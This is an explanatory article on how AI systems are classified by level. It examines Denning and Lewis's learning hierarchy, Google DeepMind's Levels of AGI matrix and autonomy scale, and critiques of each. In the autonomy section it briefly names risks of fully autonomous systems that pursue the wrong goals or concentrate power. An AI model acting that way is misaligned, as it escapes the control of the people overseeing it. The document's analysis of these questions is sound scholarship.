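# Levels of artificial intelligence, and whether current methods can reach the higher ones

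## What narrow, general and superintelligent AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking. Researchers classify AI systems by how much they can do. Narrow AI is competent at one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms all humans across a wide range of tasks. Several frameworks divide these categories into finer levels. For decades, critics have argued that the methods of the day would reach the lower levels but would need a new idea to go further. Testing that argument requires clear definitions, because people who disagree about whether machines will reach a level often mean different things by it.

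AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is a clear example of narrow AI. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, is harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, lists it as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to related tasks like designing peptides. By the definition above it is narrow, since all those tasks lie within molecular biology.

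There is no example of AGI that everyone accepts. The most prominent candidate is Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, claiming that AGI may have arrived or be imminent. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports the views of some of the people who had used the term longest. Ben Goertzel, who popularized it, said that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models, because people can ask them to do an open-ended set of things.

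Differing definitions explain much of this. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) collects about twenty definitions of AGI and related concepts. OpenAI's 2018 definition requires highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI researcher François Chollet requires a system that efficiently learns skills it was not designed or trained for. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar require a machine that performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans, which is close to what others call superintelligence. A system trained on thousands of office tasks might meet OpenAI's definition but not Chollet's.

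Nothing that exists clearly qualifies as a superintelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers, in the same collection, defined one as a machine that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly defines superintelligence as systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks. It treats AGI as a vaguer goal, since an AI could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes.

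### Claims about minds and claims about abilities

The older terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" cause much confusion. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer is a mind and literally understands things, and "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Neither term describes how many tasks a machine can do.

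Searle attacked the strong thesis with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to the ones he is given, going by their shapes alone. He becomes so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer running a program does. Some critics replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

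Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the machine's answers are as good as anyone's, so even if he is right that the machine has no mind, this doesn't show that it would fail at any task. Whether a machine counts as AGI depends on the tasks it can do. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a catalogue of sceptical arguments, leaves out arguments about inner features on the grounds that a machine that behaves intelligently will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

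The term AGI had the practical sense from the start. In a 1997 paper on future technology, Mark Gubrud used it for systems that could replace human brains in work such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle, and he added that they need not be conscious. The term then went unused until Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of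 Gubrud's paper at the time.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" in roughly this sense. Goertzel avoided the term partly because Searle had given it another meaning, and partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label for capable programs like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. He also conceded that "general" was an overstatement, because every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

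### Generality and performance

Most grading of AI depends on the distinction between performance and generality, which Deep Blue illustrates. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Morris and colleagues (2023) call these depth and breadth in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper behind the best-known scale.

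How many tasks an AI system can do depends on how well it must do them. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not write a letter. The ChatGPT of 2022 wrote passable letters, recipes, summaries and school essays, but played chess badly. At a beginner's standard, ChatGPT succeeds on a great many tasks and Deep Blue on one. At a world champion's standard, Deep Blue still succeeds on one and ChatGPT on none. If p(i) is a system's performance on task i, its generality at standard t is the number of tasks for which p(i) ≥ t. This number can only fall or stay the same as t rises.

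Performance and generality are separate measures, but a claim about generality is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and the standard for passing them. The choice matters a great deal for current systems, which do very well on some tasks and badly on others that people find no harder. Failing a single task can prevent a system from passing "all" tasks while barely changing its average score.

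Two accounts of DeepMind's scale disagree even about a simple case, AlphaGo. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* rates it as superhuman, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate it one level lower, as "virtuoso", which corresponds to the top one per cent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that the DeepMind scale allows only two values for generality, narrow and general, and they propose five. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight senses of "generality" in machine learning. One is the variety of tasks a system can already perform, and another is the capacity to learn any task through training, so a system that learns quickly but has learned little so far is general only in the second of these senses.

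Levels of AI can measure things other than performance. Some scales rank machines by how they learn. On such a scale, Deep Blue, whose engineers and chess advisers wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand, ranks below AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, although both could beat the best humans of their day. Other scales rank systems by the role they fill, from answering questions to working alone for days. A company can move a model up that scale by letting it act without asking permission, even if the model becomes no more skilled at any task. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance for this reason. Two people using different scales can therefore agree on every fact about a system but disagree about whether it has reached "level three".

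### How a frontier model is built and run

The leading current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight, which changes during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the training process in stages.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text, often with images and audio. If it gave the actual next word a probability p, its penalty is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows large as p shrinks. The training procedure slightly adjusts every weight to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has wide knowledge and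 fluent language but is not yet a reliable assistant.

Next, the developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward makes answers like the good ones more likely in future. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. With such a check, the developers can train the model on a problem without showing it how to reach the solution, as long as they can recognise a correct one.

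Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so the model can build on partial results and use more computation on harder questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a reason for each line. A reasoning model worked through the clues, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

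The product a customer uses includes more than the model. Developers connect the model to tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, and surround it with a harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. For a long job, the harness gives the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a next step, such as a command, and the harness executes it, adds the result to the record and repeats the process. This process does not change the model's weights. After a month of work on a firm's accounts, anything the model retains about them is in its notes, unless the developer trains it again.

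The harness makes it hard to say what has the ability. Burnell and colleagues compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because somebody handed them a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and the parts may be hard to separate.

### The claim and how to test it

The claim examined here is that current methods cannot reach level X without a conceptual breakthrough, where X is a named level on a named scale. "Current methods" means large neural networks that are pretrained on data, trained further by reinforcement learning, and run with tools and extra computation. A "conceptual breakthrough" means a new principle of learning or design, not more computing power, more data or refinement of known methods.

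Most versions of the claim that current methods cannot reach a given level of AI have two premises, that the level requires a certain ability and that current methods cannot supply it. AI Impacts points out that one can reject either premise. Its 2019 list of such abilities includes building causal models of the world, carrying lessons from one task to another, and using common sense. It also lists controlling a robot arm among the tasks still unsolved after decades. Its standard for human-level AI was machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could acquire everything on the list and still not meet that standard.

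A system's failure is only weak evidence for the second premise, because a larger model may succeed. A success can refute the premise, but only if the system used the methods the critic was talking about, and methods change. AI Impacts took "current methods" to mean known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas", a phrase from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and acknowledged that this was not a precise definition.

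Reasoning models can be seen as either an extension of known methods or a new idea. They combine neural networks, reinforcement learning and next-word prediction, which were all familiar in 2019, while using more computation. But they also brought gains that more pretraining alone had not delivered, after a decade in which most progress came from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains both descriptions, crediting recent gains to "new techniques" and, a few pages later, to refinement after pretraining plus extra computation at the time of use. A critic who said in 2019 that known methods would stall was wrong if reasoning models are an extension of those methods, but right if they are the new idea that was missing.

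The harness raises the same difficulty. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argues in the World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* that most of the progress of the last couple of years came from outside the network, from loops, conditionals and code interpreters. He says this "is really symbolic AI", the older tradition of explicit rules that he has long wanted to combine with neural networks. His argument counts against the view that scale alone would be enough, but it is weaker evidence that a breakthrough is needed. Loops and interpreters had existed for decades without producing systems that could write their own programs, and adding them to a network introduces no new principle.

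The wide definition of current methods given above includes reasoning models and harnesses, which favours the optimists. The fair way to offset this is to hold each critic only to what he or she wrote, by establishing for every ability who said it was impossible, by which method, and what later did it. Suppose a critic wrote in 2018 that a network trained only to predict text would never multiply long numbers reliably, and a model of 2025 does so by calling a calculator. The critic's statement still stands, but people were wrong to conclude from it that machines would need a new theory of learning before they could handle arithmetic in conversation.

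## Denning and Lewis's hierarchy of learning machines

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis rank machines by what they can learn. They published their scale in *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (2019), an article in the magazine American Scientist, and drew from it an unusually strong version of the claim that AI will stall. They suggested that no computer program may be able to reproduce human intelligence, however well it is written. Denning had already addressed the question in *Is Thinking Computable?* (1990), a column for the same magazine.

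Denning and Lewis had a practical concern about trust, because businesses and governments were using AI in sensitive work without knowing when it would fail on unfamiliar data. They thought that sorting machines by how they learn would be more informative about trustworthiness than the usual sorting by field, such as speech, vision or games. It would also let them avoid defining intelligence, which they believed has no scientific definition.

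### The seven levels

Level 0 is automation. A thermostat, an autopilot or a factory robot responds to its sensors but never learns to do anything new.

Level 1 consists of rule-based systems, which apply logical rules that people wrote. Examples include Deep Blue and XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed in 1980 for the Digital Equipment Corporation. XCON recommended configurations of the company's VAX computers based on customers' requirements, and by 1986 it was saving an estimated $25 million a year. These programs ran into difficulty because experts often could not explain their expertise as rules.

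Supervised learning, at level 2, replaces rules with examples. A trainer gives a neural network many inputs, each paired with the right output, such as photographs of faces with names. Denning and Lewis stress that these networks are fragile and inscrutable. A few pieces of masking tape can make a network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and the explanation for any answer is spread across thousands of weights.

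At level 3, unsupervised learning, machines improve without a trainer. AutoClass, which Peter Cheeseman and his colleagues at NASA built in 1988, sorted 5,425 observations from an infrared telescope into the most probable classes. It agreed with the astronomers' classification except in one case, which turned out to be a discovery. Denning and Lewis also put AlphaGo at this level, because it played huge numbers of games against a copy of itself, and each win strengthened the moves that had led to it. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess in 9 hours, the Japanese game shogi in 12 hours and Go in 13 days.

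Level 4 is multiagent interaction, in which the ability comes from many agents that each do one job. An early example is HEARSAY, a 1970s speech-recognition system. Its descendants used a "blackboard", a shared store that the agents read and update until they converge on a solution. Some of the agents can be human. After losing to Deep Blue, the chess champion Garry Kasparov invented Advanced Chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. Competent players with good programs beat the best machines of the time.

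Level 5, creative AI, would be a machine that is creative without a team's help. Denning and Lewis found only partial attempts at this. A genetic algorithm starts with random strings of instructions, scores each one and combines the best into a new generation. A US Navy robot used this method to find its way through a minefield. Ahmed Elgammal of Rutgers University and his colleagues built AICAN, a neural network that makes art, but he concluded that it was less creative than an artist using an AI tool.

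Level 6, aspirational AI, covers machines that think, understand, feel compassion or are conscious. The hierarchy's example is Cyc, a database of everyday facts that Douglas Lenat began compiling in 1984 to give machines common sense. It grew to millions of entries but never got an expert system to behave like a human.

Denning and Lewis concluded from the hierarchy that no machine yet built has any intelligence and that none works at level 5 or 6. They argued that AI is improving at levels 2 to 4 but not advancing toward the top two. They also concluded that human intelligence is not computable, which they called a "tantalizing" and "likely unpopular" conclusion.

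### Whether the levels form a ladder

The order of the levels depends on a single rule, that machines at each level can learn some functions that machines at lower levels cannot. To prove this, one would have to name such a function for every level and show that no lower-level machine could ever learn it. Denning and Lewis call their grouping "scientifically quantifiable", but they offer no such function and no measurement.

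A reader, A. Louise Perkins, raised the problem in *Hierarchy of Learning* (Perkins, Denning and Lewis, 2020), an exchange of letters in the magazine. She could not find a clear division between the levels. She pointed out that a lower-level machine can take input from many agents, so multiagent interaction may not be a separate level. Denning and Lewis answered by restating the rule. They also granted that the levels overlap, since an unsupervised machine can also learn under supervision.

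Denning and Lewis's best-known example of level 3, AlphaGo, also belongs at level 2, because the version that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 learned from human games as well as from playing against itself. They wrote that it began with the rules of the game and no example games, but that describes AlphaGo Zero, which came out in 2017. Earlier versions first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, according to Quanta Magazine (2017). DeepMind (2017) describes AlphaGo Zero as the version that skipped the human games and started from random play.

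A modern language model is harder still to place because its training and use can span levels 2 to 4. Its pretraining uses unlabelled text, which suggests level 3, although one could argue for level 2 because the next word acts as the right answer. Later tuning on examples is supervised learning, which is level 2, while the 2019 scale puts training by reward at level 3 with AlphaGo. If developers run several copies that divide up a job and share notes, the result is a level 4 system, much like a blackboard system.

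A level on this scale therefore describes how engineers made a machine and is a poor guide to what it can do. A program that sorts stars into classes is at level 3, as is a network trained on much of the internet. Developers can also make a model far more capable with more of the same kinds of training, without changing its level. The scale is more useful for its original purpose. Evaluators who know that a system learned from examples have a reason to test it on inputs unlike those examples, and if they know that it follows written rules, they can have the rules inspected.

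Perkins noticed a different problem with the top two levels, which describe goals, whereas the lower ones describe methods. A machine could therefore reach level 5 by the methods of level 3, and language models may have begun to do so by producing new mathematical proofs. But any machine whose makers know how it learns can already be classified at level 4 or below, so Denning and Lewis can go on saying that AI is only getting better at the lower levels, whatever it achieves. In their reply to Perkins, they admitted that levels 5 and 6 are "a little different", on the grounds that no such machine exists.

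### The revision of 2024

Denning and Lewis revised the scale after chatbots became popular, in "An AI Learning Hierarchy" (*Communications of the ACM*, December 2024). The scale now has eight levels.

| Level | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automation | Basic automation |
| 1 | Rule-based systems | Rule-based systems |
| 2 | Supervised learning | Supervised learning |
| 3 | Unsupervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
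| 4 | Multiagent interactions | Generative AI |
| 5 | Creative AI | Reinforcement learning |
| 6 | Aspirational AI | Human-machine interaction |
| 7 | (none) | Aspirational AI |

The hierarchy no longer has a level for creative AI. Denning and Lewis note only that people disagree about whether generative AI is creative, with sceptics pointing to human creations that are not inferences from earlier knowledge. Multiagent systems are now part of the human-machine interaction level, which they say people can often reach with simple interfaces and no AI tools.

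The new levels do not separate the machines any better. Denning and Lewis note that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to finish training ChatGPT, which puts it at both level 4 and level 5. They list AlphaFold under reinforcement learning, but it learned mainly from known protein structures, which is supervised learning.

They also reworded the rule so that one machine is more powerful than another if, "in a reasonable time", it can learn some tasks that the other cannot. This does not produce a ranking. AlphaZero could learn to play Go better than any human but could not learn to write a letter, while the ChatGPT of 2022 could learn to write a letter but not to play Go at that level, so by the new rule each is more powerful than the other. A proper ranking would also require the stronger machine to be able to learn everything the weaker one can.

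The phrase about reasonable time does answer a different objection. Denning and Lewis now acknowledge that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, although the underlying theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. So a supervised network might in principle match what a higher machine learns, given the right examples. In Go, nobody had examples of play better than the best humans' until self-play generated them. That is a large practical advantage in the supply of data and the resources needed for learning, but it doesn't put a function permanently out of the lower machine's reach.

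In 2024 Denning and Lewis thought the hierarchy could serve as a model of progress, with machines approaching AGI as their learning power grew. Denning abandoned this view a year later in *Three AI Futures*, which he wrote alone for Communications of the ACM. He wrote that the most powerful machines combine generative AI with reinforcement learning, and that there is little evidence they are anywhere close to AGI. He concluded that such hierarchies "give no useful insight about progress toward the singularity", the point at which machines would surpass people or merge with them.

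### Whether human intelligence is computable

A function is computable if some program would give the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. To show that a function is not computable, one must rule out every possible program. Alan Turing did this in 1936 for the problem of determining whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always determine this. Somebody could then write a program D that reads any program's text, uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

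*Will AI Succeed?*, which argues that AI can succeed, covers a similar argument about the human mind by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Lucas argued that a person can see that the statement is true, and so cannot be a machine following those rules. The usual reply is that the person can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules complicated enough to match a mind.

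Denning and Lewis offer no argument of this type. They infer that nobody can build an intelligent machine from the fact that nobody has, and that does not follow. Nobody has built a perfect chess player either, yet perfect chess is computable, because a program could in principle work through the game's finite number of positions. Decades of failure are some evidence that a task is hard, but in 2015 the same evidence would have counted against a program beating a Go champion.

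Denning and Lewis designed a scale that needs no definition of intelligence, then used it to argue that machines have none. The scale cannot show this because it does not measure intelligence. People who start from a definition can reach the opposite conclusion about the same machines. A commentary in Nature, for example, declared that language models already have general intelligence by the standard people apply to one another. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes that claim.

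The 2019 article also argues that intelligence depends on the structure of the brain and on life among other people. If so, software running in isolation would lack something essential, but that might be only the right body, experience and company. Lacking those would not make intelligence impossible to compute. By 2024 Denning and Lewis had softened their conclusion to an "intriguing possibility", though they still insisted that no machine is the slightest bit intelligent.

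Denning has since put more weight on tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but cannot put into words. His book *Turing's Mistake* (Denning, 2026) presents it as the main obstacle to AGI. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of tacit knowledge: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture. Denning argues that computers can process only what somebody has encoded in physical form, and that nobody knows how to encode tacit knowledge. For example, a virtuoso violinist cannot tell a pupil or a machine how to play beautifully.

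This is a good explanation of why Cyc and the expert systems failed, since their builders had to write the knowledge down. It works less well against machines that learn. Few people can say how they recognise a friend's face, but Denning and Lewis's own example of supervised learning is a network that learns to recognise faces from photographs and names. Denning also accepts that neural networks develop tacit knowledge, which people cannot read. He adds that a robot could not know how the violinist feels, but this point, like Searle's Chinese room, is about minds and leaves open how well the robot might play.

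Denning's one prediction about behaviour is that larger language models will not acquire human culture or produce thought indistinguishable from a person's, which he takes to be the aim of the Turing test. People already disagree about whether this has happened. Some believe that language models have passed the test, as Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?*, and others believe that they have passed it without being intelligent.

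Denning has changed his mind about whether systems of many interacting agents have any intelligence. In 2019 he and Lewis held that no machine at levels 0 to 4 had any, including these systems. According to the publisher's description of *Turing's Mistake*, "non-human machine intelligence" is already emerging in networks of AI agents. Denning expects it to stay below the human level but still cause severe problems, which he considers a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

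## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Eight researchers at Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to Denning and Lewis, grading a machine by what it can do and disregarding how it learned to do it. They released *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* in November 2023, presented the framework at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), and revised the text in September 2025. They wanted to give people common terms for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress.

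### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues analysed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses. The principle that matters most for disputes about breakthroughs is that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes. A machine can therefore count as AGI whatever method its builders used, even if it is not conscious and does not think as people do.

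A definition should also cover generality and performance. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones, so a system that cannot fold clothes could still be AGI. In metacognitive tasks, a system manages its own thinking, for example by learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues consider learning new skills essential to generality, because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use in advance. They add that a system may reach the next level faster once it acquires this ability.

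Two more principles concern how to test for AGI. A system qualifies by its potential, so it need only be able to do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it. If deployment were required, a legal ban could stop a capable system from counting as AGI. The tests should also have ecological validity, which means that they resemble things people do and value in ordinary life. The sixth principle, which led Morris and colleagues to use levels, is that a definition should mark stages on the path to AGI and not just the endpoint, much as car engineers define levels of automated driving.

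Potential and ecological validity can conflict, as the image generator DALL-E 2 illustrates. Morris and colleagues estimated that it was expert in theory but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. Skilled users sold prompts in online marketplaces. Testing DALL-E 2 with the best available prompts would measure its potential, and testing it with ordinary users' prompts would be more realistic, but the two tests could put it at different levels.

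### The matrix

The framework is a table with six levels of performance and two columns, for narrow and general systems. Levels 2 to 4 compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
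| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson; language models for short essays and simple code | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
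| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

SHRDLU, one of the examples, was a program from around 1970 that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English commands. Amazon Mechanical Turk, another example, is a website that lets software send small jobs to paid workers. It can handle almost any kind of task, but people do the thinking, so it is general without being AI.

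The 2025 revision renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", without changing its threshold. It cites a paper on AGI safety by Rohin Shah and colleagues (2025) for the new name. In the disagreement about AlphaGo described earlier, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel correctly report where Morris and colleagues placed it. The matrix puts AlphaGo at level 4 and its successor, AlphaZero, at level 5.

These placements are estimates, and some are rough. The paper rates DALL-E 2 as Expert on the grounds that its images were better than most people could draw. But the Expert level requires a system to do better than 90 per cent of people who have the skill, so the comparison should have been with illustrators.

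The Competent level, which Morris and colleagues consider closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, may also be harder to reach than it sounds, because the comparison group changes with each task. A typical accountant is around the 50th percentile in accounting but cannot translate Korean as well as a typical translator or diagnose a rash as well as a typical doctor. If the tasks include specialist work, no single person would be Competent at most of them. A machine at this level would match a workforce of average specialists, which is a higher standard than matching one person at most cognitive tasks.

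At level 5, the tasks might include some that people cannot do at all. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. It would outperform all humans at such tasks by being able to do them.

### Which tasks, and how many of them

The percentiles make the standard for each task fairly precise, but Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count, what share of them a general system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. They write that passing "the majority" of a future test would be enough in practice. They then say they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100 per cent.

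Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a system at least matches an unskilled person on all of them. It reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 85, the 90th on 60 and the 99th on 30. Its level is the highest one whose standard it meets on the required share of tasks, so its level depends on what share is required.

Suppose a system reaches at least the 50th percentile on 85 of 100 tasks, the 90th on 60 and the 99th on 30. Its level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". If more than half is enough, the system is Expert. If the required share is 80 per cent, it is Competent, and if the share is 90 per cent, it is only Emerging.

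The choice of tasks has just as large an effect. Suppose the testers add 20 projects that take several days each, and the system handles them no better than an unskilled person. It now reaches the 50th percentile on 85 of 120 tasks, or 71 per cent, and the 90th on 60, which is exactly half. Although its abilities haven't changed, it drops from Expert to Competent under the rule of more than half, and from Competent to Emerging under the 80 per cent rule.

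Testers can change the result by dividing the same work into tasks differently. If they counted translation as hundreds of tasks, one for each pair of languages, instead of as a single task, a model that translates well would pass a larger share of the tasks. If they required systems to learn new skills, a system could pass 99 tasks out of 100 and still fail to qualify. They must also decide what tools the people in the comparison may use, since an engineer with modern software is much harder to beat than one without it.

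Morris and colleagues left these questions open partly because nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, and they think people from many organisations and disciplines should help choose the tasks. They also point out that individual people are generally intelligent without being good at everything, so a requirement of 100 per cent would be too strict.

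These problems matter little when comparing two systems on the same tasks, but they complicate the claim that current methods cannot reach Competent AGI. A critic who requires success on 90 per cent of tasks and an optimist who requires more than half could look at the same scores and both claim to be right. To make the claim testable, the critic has to specify the tasks and the share before seeing the results.

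### Where current models stand

In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 at Emerging AGI. They judged these chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. The 2025 revision keeps this judgement and still dates it to September 2023.

No model released in 2026 has an official level. In March 2026, three of the paper's eight authors, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, wrote with Burnell and colleagues that there was still "no clear framework for measuring progress" toward AGI. They proposed a different approach, testing ten mental faculties separately.

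People outside Google DeepMind have also applied the levels. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd concluded in spring 2026 that models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not yet Competent AGI. He thought the best models were superhuman at reading and recalling information, and expert at programming tasks that take several hours. But he thought they were worse than almost all humans at piloting a drone, dealing with scammers, learning from long experience, and managing anything that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom.

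Todd's conclusion depends on a strict reading of "most". He lists kinds of tasks the models are weak at, but doesn't estimate what share of all cognitive tasks these make up. If "most" meant only more than half, his evidence would be compatible with a Competent rating or even a higher one. He wrote before OpenAI released Astra, so his list may be out of date.

Some people reply to assessments like Todd's that the models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right harness. Todd thinks some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that if the harness does not exist yet, neither does AGI. The principle of potential does not help his opponents much, because it covers finished systems that have not been deployed, and nobody can run the tests on a system that has not been built.

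*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, published by the consultancy Forrester in September 2026, appears to contradict Todd, but it uses Forrester's own scale. The stages are competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent. AGI at the competent stage works within a specific domain under close supervision. On DeepMind's matrix, a system limited to one domain would be narrow AI, however well it performed.

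### Capability and autonomy

Morris and colleagues have a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work. For each degree of autonomy, they estimate how capable a system would have to be for the arrangement to work well.

| Autonomy | Division of work | Example | Capability likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None needed |
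| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work when a person asks | Summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, with guidance or help from a person | Advancing scientific research | Expert AGI |
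| 5: Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI |

A general system can be a useful consultant at a lower performance level than a narrow system can, because its abilities are uneven. An Emerging AGI is at best somewhat better than an unskilled person at most tasks, but it may be Competent or even Expert at some, and people can consult it about those tasks.

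Morris and colleagues write that greater capability "unlocks" new ways of working but does not determine which one people choose. A school might have a program that writes excellent essays and still make its pupils write their own so that they learn. People may also keep AI out of a task because they enjoy doing it themselves, to test someone's skill, or for safety when conditions are unsuitable for the machine. A hospital could limit a system that diagnoses better than its doctors to advising them, so that a highly capable system would have little autonomy.

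A weak system can also be given high autonomy, although it is likely to do badly without supervision. For high autonomy to work, a system must be skilled at the task and must also recognise when a problem is beyond its ability and consult a person. Morris and colleagues assume that a system at the fifth level of autonomy can be trusted to act as people intend without constant oversight. The risks they associate with that level include systems that pursue the wrong goals and a concentration of power.

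Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade autonomy, from A.0 to A.5, and a more general system can get a much lower grade than a narrow one. They give a Waymo self-driving car A.4 and ChatGPT-3.5 only A.2, although ChatGPT can do many more kinds of task. The car drives without human control in most situations, while ChatGPT waits for a person to set each task and check the answer. They consider full autonomy a desirable goal only if a system's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are tightly limited and it reliably does what people want.

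### Narrow or general, with nothing in between

The matrix has six levels of performance but only two columns for generality. In the 100-task example, if a general system must pass more than half of the tasks, systems that pass 2 tasks and 45 tasks are both classed as narrow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property", and argue that forecasting an AI agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose a graded scale and rate four systems on it.

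| Grade | What the system can do | Systems they rated |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

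The objection is a fair criticism of the matrix but not of the idea behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, and that range can be any size. Burnell and colleagues likewise say the 2023 framework treats intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh present their scale as building on the earlier one.

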